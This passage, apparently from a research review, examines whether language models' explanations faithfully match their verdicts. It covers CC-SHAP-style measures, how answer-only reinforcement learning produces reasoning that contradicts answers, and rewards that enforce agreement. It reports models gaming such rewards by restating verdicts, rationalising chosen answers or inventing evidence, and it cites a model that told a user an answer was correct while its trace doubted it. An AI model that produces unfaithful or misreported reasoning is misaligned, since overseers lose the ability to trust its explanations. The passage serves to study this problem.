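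| Model | CC-SHAP, base | CC-SHAP, chat | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | −0.11 | 0.13 | 23% | 21% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | −0.08 | 0.15 | 23% | 44% |
| Mistral 7B | −0.08 | 0.18 | 33% | 54% |
| Falcon 7B | 0.07 | 0.16 | 25% | 25% |
| Falcon 40B | 0.10 | 0.01 | 41% | 35% |

The scores are all fairly close to zero, with no clear trend by size. But half of these models got fewer than 33% of the labels right, which is worse than guessing. A low score from a model that can't do the task is weak evidence about how a competent model's verdict relates to its explanation.

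CC-SHAP scores also varied little between runs, even when the model wrote a different explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank consider this an advantage over other tests. It may also be a weakness, because a measure of explanations should change when the explanation changes substantially.

### Results on newer and larger models

CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example, so larger studies have mostly used faster substitutes. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) compared more than 85,000 answers with 428,000 explanations from two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They estimated the importance of input words with LIME, which masks words and fits a simple model to the effects, and with Layer Integrated Gradients (LIG), which adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one.

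They also replaced cosine similarity with Spearman correlation, which compares only how the words rank by importance. In the invented example, it would be 1 for explanation A and −0.5 for explanation B. For the 8-billion-parameter model on a set of commonsense questions, the average cosine similarity was 0.08 with LIME and 0.02 with LIG, while the average Spearman correlation was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with LIG. The weights of the input words therefore differed considerably between the model's answers and its explanations, but their rankings were somewhat similar. Scores were about the same for right and wrong answers.

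Admoni and colleagues found that cosine similarity barely differed between explanations, which may be why CC-SHAP is so stable. Rank correlation varied more. When the 3-billion-parameter model answered "windy" to a question about sails, an explanation that wind fills sails scored 0.25, while one that focused on calm seas scored 0.08.

However, the two ways of estimating importance, LIME and LIG, often disagree about which explanations are good. The model wrote five explanations for each answer, and the two methods chose the same one as best about 20% of the time. Their top threes overlapped by about 0.6. Two random rankings of five explanations would produce the same figures, though Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement. An explanation's score therefore seems to depend heavily on the method.

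Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested CC-SHAP by creating explanations whose faithfulness they already knew. They gave one copy of a model the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher and another copy the false fact that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation that she is a researcher is faithful only for the first copy. A good measure should score the faithful explanation higher than the unfaithful one, which random scoring would do half the time.

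On this fact-checking task, CC-SHAP scored the faithful explanation higher 55.4% of the time for Qwen2.5 7B and 54.0% for Gemma-2 9B. On the other three tasks, this rate ranged from 34.5% to 89.8%. Both extremes come from an analogy task in which the models often didn't adopt the false facts, so the fact-checking results are more trustworthy. CC-SHAP did better than the two other measures Zaman and Srivastava applied to explanations written after the answer. But those measures give only pass-or-fail scores, which makes ties more likely, and the experiment counts every tie as a failure.

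CC-SHAP probably did poorly on fact-checking because it compares which words matter, not what the explanation states about them. "Rihanna is a researcher" and "Rihanna is a lawyer" probably depend on much the same words in the question. For the same reason, CC-SHAP could give a high score to a verdict and explanation that don't match. In the Millers output, for example, "Supports" and the statement that the evidence leaves the question open could both depend on "CBS" and "aired".

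Yeo and colleagues use activation patching to extend the comparison to the model's layers. They replace key words so that the answer changes, then restore the model's original internal state at one word and one layer. The more this raises the probability of the original output, the more that state matters. Repeating this across words and layers gives one grid of effects for the answer and another for the explanation, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two grids.

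On CoS-E, this score was 0.39 for the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma-2 and 0.37 for the 27-billion-parameter version, while CC-SHAP fell from 0.89 to 0.15. Yeo and colleagues argue that CC-SHAP is less reliable because masking creates inputs unlike any in training. In their check, SHAP rarely gave the most weight to the words that changed the answer, whereas activation patching did so in nearly 95% of cases. However, the check favors patching, which measures recovery after those same words are altered.

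Evidence on larger models is limited. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, tested whether compressing a model makes its explanations less faithful. They used CC-SHAP on models of up to 72 billion parameters, with e-SNLI and a health fact-checking dataset among the tasks. The typical decline was at most 3.9% across their faithfulness measures, and larger models declined less. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) says that existing faithfulness measures do not scale to the most advanced models, but finds that explanations help predict what those models will do.

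*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, so a single run is not definitive. Averaging over several runs would help with this variation, but not with the disagreement between LIME and LIG.

Other recent tests consider what the explanation states. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) changes one concept in a question at a time, measures the effect on the answer, and compares it with how often the explanations imply that the concept mattered. *NeuroFaith* (2025) identifies the key concepts in an explanation and tests inside the model whether they influence its prediction. If a joint model answered "contradiction" only because of the word "sleeping", changing the uniform to a hat would not change the verdict. An explanation that relied on the uniform would fail such a test, even though it agreed with the verdict.

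## Training with and without a reward for agreement

Most of the joint models described so far learned by imitating reference verdicts and explanations, which encouraged agreement only indirectly. Many newer language models also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own text and training makes high-scoring text more likely. In the most common version, the model writes its reasoning before its answer, the same order as in E-BART, but it has no reference explanation to imitate and only the answer affects the score.

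### Why answer-only rewards allow mismatches

A widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model generates a group of responses to each question, and a simple program gives each response a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The algorithm then calculates each response's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

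Training raises the probability of every word in a response with a positive advantage and lowers it for every word in a response with a negative one. Suppose a fact-checker generates four responses to the claim about The Millers, for which the correct verdict is "supported":

| The reasoning argues for | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Supported | 1 | +1 |
| Not enough information | Supported | 1 | +1 |
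| Supported | Not enough information | 0 | −1 |
| Not enough information | Not enough information | 0 | −1 |

The second response contradicts itself, but training reinforces it exactly as much as the first. The third contains sound reasoning, which training discourages because the wrong verdict follows it.

Answer-only rewards still favour good reasoning to the extent that it makes the right answer more likely. If a model always answered in line with its reasoning, the second and third responses would never occur. But the answer can also depend directly on the input, and the more it does, the less the reasoning affects the reward. If the model gives its verdict first, every explanation that could follow it earns the same reward, so on average the reward doesn't push the explanation in any particular direction.

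Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* that a model can also answer multiple-choice questions correctly by guessing. If a model reasons correctly on 60% of questions and guesses among three options on the rest, 18% of its correct answers are guesses. On a set of geometry questions, training raised accuracy by 5.6 points in multiple-choice form and by 12.0 points in open-ended form. Fact-checking models usually choose among three verdicts, so they could also earn rewards by guessing.

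### How agreement changes during training

In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text, using rewards based only on its final answers. A judge model checked whether the reasoning supported the final answer. In one failure, the reasoning derived X = −11 but the final answer was 10. The inconsistency rate rose from 6% at training step 60 to 19% at step 140.

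Average accuracy rose from 49.0% to 53.6% after training, but the share of responses with both a correct answer and consistent reasoning rose only from 47.3% to 47.4%. Nearly all of the net gain in accuracy therefore came from correct answers whose reasoning didn't support them.

*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller decline in agreement for a version of the same model that had already learned from written examples of reasoning. After GRPO, agreement fell from 85.2% to 81.3% on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, and from 82.3% to 79.7% on MMVU, a test with expert-level questions about videos. Average accuracy rose by 0.4 points on video tests and 1.5 points on mathematics, although accuracy on MMVU fell slightly. Human experts also found less agreement after training,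 but they checked only 50 responses per test, and the difference was three responses on one test and two on the other.

Their second test had the opposite result. They gave the model its own reasoning again with the answer options in a different order and checked whether it chose the same option. On MMVU, it did so 31.4% of the time before GRPO and 49.8% after. The low starting score seems to come from reasoning that ends with a phrase like "thus the answer is (C)". After shuffling, C is a different option, so a model that follows its reasoning literally fails the test. The test therefore doesn't measure whether the text supports the answer.

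In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined how the gap between reasoning and answer develops in four models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. GPT-5 judged about 719,000 responses from early, middle and late in training. Inconsistency persisted throughout and often grew. It was lower on perception tasks, where the model can often read the answer directly from the image, than on multi-step mathematics and puzzles. When the reasoning and the answer conflicted, the answer was more often correct. Cao and colleagues infer that answer-only rewards teach models shortcuts that bypass the written reasoning.

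Huang and colleagues found the opposite pattern in another model, Video-R1-7B. On MMVU, 18.4% of its responses had correct reasoning and a wrong answer, and only 2.5% had wrong reasoning and a correct answer. So there is no general rule about whether to trust the reasoning or the answer when they conflict.

The rates also depend on what counts as inconsistent. Cao and colleagues include reasoning that never reaches a conclusion, which is probably why their smallest model had an inconsistency rate of 100% on one set of puzzles. For one of their 7-billion-parameter models on the MathVision test, they report a rate of 15.8% in one place and a breakdown that adds up to 60.7% in another. The lower figure presumably leaves out responses from which the judge could not extract both reasoning and an answer.

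All these results come from questions about images or videos, but the problem also occurs in text-only models. In *CLARITY*, the closest evidence to fact-checking, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained such models on multiple-choice exam questions in law and medicine. On questions from a Chinese judicial exam, answer-only training raised accuracy from 29.3% to 58.5%, but it also raised inconsistency from 7% to 31%.

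The size of the increase may not carry over to fact-checking. The legal questions can have several correct options, and an answer earns a reward only if it includes all of them and no others. A fact-checker picks a single verdict, so there are fewer ways for its text and verdict to differ. The judge's assessments also correlated imperfectly with a human annotator's (0.61). I expect answer-only training to weaken agreement in fact-checkers too, but these experiments don't show by how much.

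### Three types of mismatch

Lin and colleagues divide the mismatches into three types. One of their exam questions can illustrate all of them. A company agrees to buy equipment it has borrowed, and the seller keeps ownership until payment. A fire then destroys the equipment before the buyer pays. The options are that the buyer bears the loss (A), that the seller bears it (B), that the buyer must still pay (C), and that the agreement about ownership has to be in writing (D). The correct answer is A and C. The responses in this table are invented:

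| Type | What happens | Options the reasoning endorses | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-exclusion | The reasoning rejects every option, but the answer includes some of them | None | A and C |
| Over-selection | The reasoning endorses more options than the answer includes | A, C and D | A and C |
| Dissociated answer | The reasoning endorses one option, but the answer is a different one | B | A and C |

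All three responses would earn the full answer-only reward. After answer-only training, the real model's response mixed these types. Its reasoning supported A and D and rejected C on the grounds that the destroyed equipment no longer had any value, but its final answer was A and C.

Over-selection and dissociated answers accounted for most of the increase during training. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a growing failure to rule out wrong options. The Millers output resembles over-selection because its explanation first supports the claim and then suggests the evidence is insufficient.

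### Four rewards for agreement

**Shuffled options.** Huang and colleagues turned their shuffling test into a reward called ACRE. The model answers once, then answers again from the same reasoning with the options in a new order. It earns a bonus on top of the usual reward for a correct first answer:

| The two answers | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Same, and correct | 1 |
| Different, and one is correct | 0.9 |
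| Same, but wrong | 0.3 |
| Different, and both wrong | 0 |

Compared with answer-only training, ACRE raised judged agreement from 81.3% to 87.5% on MathVista and from 79.7% to 82.8% on MMVU. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 points on video tests and 1.5 points on mathematics. Most of the video gain came from MMVU, which the team had also used to compare bonus values, so that gain may be inflated.

ACRE adds only 0.1 to the reward for agreement when the first answer is correct. This has little effect in a group that mixes right and wrong answers. But if every first answer in the group is correct, dividing by the standard deviation scales this 0.1 up to a full-sized advantage. ACRE therefore rewards agreement mainly on questions the model already answers reliably. It would need changes for fact-checking, because "supported" means the same thing wherever it appears in a list.

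CORA scores consistency with a small judge model based on ModernBERT, a pretrained text encoder. The judge treats the question and reasoning as a premise and the final answer as a hypothesis, much as in natural language inference. The reward is proportional to the judge's estimated probability that the reasoning supports the answer. This rule would be easy to apply to fact-checking, with the claim and evidence in place of the question. On held-out examples, the judge was right 87% of the time overall and 81% on mathematics.

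Adding this score to the answer reward can cause trouble late in training, when most responses in a group are equally correct and differ only in consistency. The consistency score then determines nearly all of the advantage. CORA instead normalises the two rewards separately:

A = α · (normalised task reward) + β · (normalised consistency reward)

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, α was 1 and β was 0.05 or 0.5, depending on the task. Each cell below gives the inconsistency rate, then the accuracy.

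| Test | Answer-only reward | CORA | Rewards simply added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench (perception) | 8.1%, 77.8% | 7.4%, 78.2% | 1.2%, 76.1% |
| MathVision | 15.8%, 13.0% | 8.3%, 17.0% | 10.6%, 14.1% |
| MathVista | 9.9%, 67.9% | 6.5%, 69.3% | 0.5%, 68.1% |
| PuzzleVQA | 16.3%, 76.1% | 3.4%, 76.6% | 0.6%, 75.3% |
| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 12.5%, 31.3% | 2.5%, 31.8% | 3.3%, 30.8% |

Simply adding the rewards produced the lowest inconsistency on three tests but lower accuracy than CORA on all five. CORA's results were also mixed on smaller models. For the 2-billion-parameter model on MathVision, inconsistency rose from 47.0% to 54.8% and accuracy fell from 15.4% to 11.7%. Cao and colleagues suggest that a consistency reward has little effect when a model's reasoning is incomplete or empty.

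**Group ranking.** Jia and colleagues have a language model compare all the correct responses to a question and rank them by the quality of their reasoning. With n correct responses, each one's raw score is

s = (number ranked below it + half the number tied with it) / (n − 1)

The method subtracts the average score from each score and adds the result to the usual reward of 1 for a correct response. If response A ranks first, B and C tie, and D ranks last, the raw scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the final rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. The lowest-ranked correct response still gets more than a wrong one, which gets zero.

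When training also rewarded correct responses by ranking them for consistency, accuracy rose from 53.6% with answer-only training to 55.9%, and the share of responses that were both correct and consistent rose from 47.4% to 54.7%. That share rose to only 52.3% when the language model scored each response separately instead. Because the ranking is relative, if all the correct responses contradict themselves equally badly, they tie and none loses reward.

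**Matching the endorsed options.** CLARity, the method from Lin and colleagues, first trains the model to discuss the options one at a time. In the second stage, a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model lists the options that the reasoning endorses. If the list differs from the final answer, the response loses one point. Leaving aside a small penalty for bad formatting, the rewards are:

| | Reasoning matches the answer | Reasoning doesn't match |
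|---|---|---|
| **Answer correct** | 1 | 0 |
| **Answer wrong** | 0 | −1 |

CLARity gives a correct answer with contradictory reasoning no more reward than a wrong answer with matching reasoning. It also turns easy questions into harder ones by recombining their options. Across law and medicine, agreement rose from 75.3% with answer-only training to 91.8%, while accuracy went from 61.1% to 61.3%. Lin and colleagues report a 7.5% improvement in accuracy, but that figure counts only answers that are both correct and consistent. Without the recombined questions, agreement was almost as high, at 91.6%, but accuracy fell to 59.3%.

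Three of these studies also measured agreement before reinforcement learning:

| Method and test | Before reinforcement learning | After answer-only training | With the added reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE, MathVista | 85.2% | 81.3% | 87.5% |
| ACRE, MMVU | 82.3% | 79.7% | 82.8% |
| Group ranking, correct answers only | 96.5% | 88.4% | 97.9% |
| CLARity, law and medicine | 90.5% | 75.3% | 91.8% |

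The added rewards mainly served to restore the agreement that answer-only training had removed, and they kept the gains in accuracy. Agreement ended only 0.5 to 2.3 points above its starting level.

### Penalties in supervised training

Developers can also penalise disagreement without reinforcement learning, as in MEVER's consistency regulariser and LOREN's penalty for conflicts between phrase verdicts and the final verdict. These penalties have to be differentiable, meaning that training can calculate how a small change in the model would change them. MEVER therefore uses a small classifier attached to the model. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each finished response, so the judge can be any language model, but training has to generate and judge many responses.

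A different supervised method, from *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), changes the training examples. It finds the input word that most influences the model's own prediction, then trains the model to name that word as its explanation. For a post about hating to wake up early, the target might be "hate". A second type of target replaces that word to change the prediction, as in "I love waking up early".

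These targets depend on the model's prediction, whether or not it was correct. If a model answered "contradiction" because of the word "sleeping", this method would train it to name "sleeping" instead of the uniform. That addresses faithfulness more directly than an agreement penalty does, but a single word is a poor explanation of a verdict that depends on several pieces of evidence.

### What an agreement reward can secure

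A model can earn an agreement reward by restating its verdict, the same weakness that *FRAME* identified in consistency metrics. Some reward rules make this especially easy. Fan, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs*, reward reasoning for sharing words with the answer and the question:

similarity = shared concepts / the larger of the two texts' concept counts

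If the answer is "a dog barking", reasoning that consists only of "a dog barking" gets the maximum similarity score. A careful argument scores lower because it contains more concepts, while "not a dog barking" still scores highly. Fan and colleagues combine the similarity reward with others for correctness and structured reasoning, which may limit the damage.

Something similar happened when Lin and colleagues removed CLARity's first stage. Responses became much shorter and their quality fell. On the equipment question, the model stated early in its reasoning that "The correct answers are A and C", then briefly justified each option. The reasoning matched the answer, but it had become a short justification of an answer already given.

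Even the full version of CLARity can reward a faulty argument. In its response to the same question, the model reasoned that the agreement about ownership should be in writing, "making Option D incorrect". But Option D says that the agreement should be in writing, so the argument supports the option it rejects. The reward depends only on which options the reasoning calls correct. Those were A and C, which matched the final answer, so the response would have passed.

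A model can also fit its text to a verdict it has already chosen. In *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (2026), a language model writes a rationale for each of two competing verdicts on the same claim. GPT-4 generally rated the rationales for the correct verdict as more informative and sound, so a rationale's quality is some evidence of which verdict is right. But a model would earn an agreement reward for either rationale, as long as it gave the matching verdict.

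An explanation that relies on invented evidence would also earn a reward for agreement. In an example from *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, the claim is that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed to the US Supreme Court on October 26, 2020. The evidence shows that she was appointed but gives no date. The model outputs "refuted", and its explanation gives the confirmation date as September 26, which the model made up. The explanation still fully supports the verdict.

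Many current reasoning models further complicate a reward for agreement because they write a long reasoning trace, then a separate explanation for the user, and then the answer. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that wrote in its trace that its result was not among the options and might be a miscalculation, then told the user that option A was the correct answer based on the information provided. A reward that compared only the user-facing text with the answer would miss the conflict with the trace. Yang and colleagues also found that telling models to skip or shorten their reasoning increased such inconsistencies.

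A stronger reward would check the argument itself, as *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does for logic problems. The labels are true, false and unknown, which closely resemble those in natural language inference. The model writes one argument that a statement is true, one that it is false, and one that the information is insufficient. For the first two, it also writes a formal proof, which the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects. Each argument gets its own reward, based partly on whether it is consistent with the proof result and the final answer. Accuracy was on average 1.8 to 6.4% higher than with the best competing methods, depending on the model.

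Lean would reject an explanation that only restated the verdict. However, Lean has no proof to check when the answer is "unknown". The equivalent verdict in fact-checking is "not enough information", which E-BART's explanation of the Millers claim wrongly suggested. Most news claims are also hard to translate into formal logic. A valid proof shows that the conclusion follows from the premises, but it doesn't show that the model relied on the proof to choose its answer.

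### Fact-checkers trained on verdicts and explanations

Recent fact-checking systems differ in whether they reward agreement at all. *Veri-R1* (2025) trains a claim verifier with reinforcement learning, using the reward

R = R_label · w + R_evidence + R_format

R_label is 2 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. R_evidence measures the overlap between the evidence the model selects and the reference evidence. For "supported" and "refuted", w reduces the credit for a correct verdict unless the model selects all the reference evidence, so lucky guesses earn less reward. But none of the terms compares the reasoning with the verdict, so a response that selected the right sentence about The Millers, argued that the sentence left the question open and answered "supported" would earn the full reward.

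*Co-FactChecker* (2026) includes agreement in its reward. A large reasoning model scores responses on four criteria. One is whether the verdict reflects all the important reasoning steps, so a plain verdict of "false" counts as inconsistent if the reasoning finds that the claim is partly true. Another is whether the explanation reflects the same steps without cherry-picking, which covers explanations that match the verdict but leave out reasoning that pointed the other way.

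*REFLEX* takes a third approach, steering the internal activations of a jointly trained model. On claims from the RAW-FC dataset, steering raised the verdicts' macro F1 from 60.59 to 64.99. ChatGPT also rated the explanations for "misleadingness", meaning inconsistency with the claim's label. The average score improved from 1.90 to 1.79. If that label is the dataset's rather than the model's verdict, more accurate outputs would improve the score even if agreement between verdicts and explanations stayed the same.

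No published study appears to report how often a current language-model fact-checker gives one verdict and explains another, which misleadingness scores don't measure. The nearest evidence is from *SMARTER*, a system that detects toxic text, where a judge model rated explanations as supporting the system's label at a consistently high rate. Running a judge model on a system like *Veri-R1* at several points in training would measure the mismatch rate in fact-checking and test whether agreement declines there as it does on exam and image questions.
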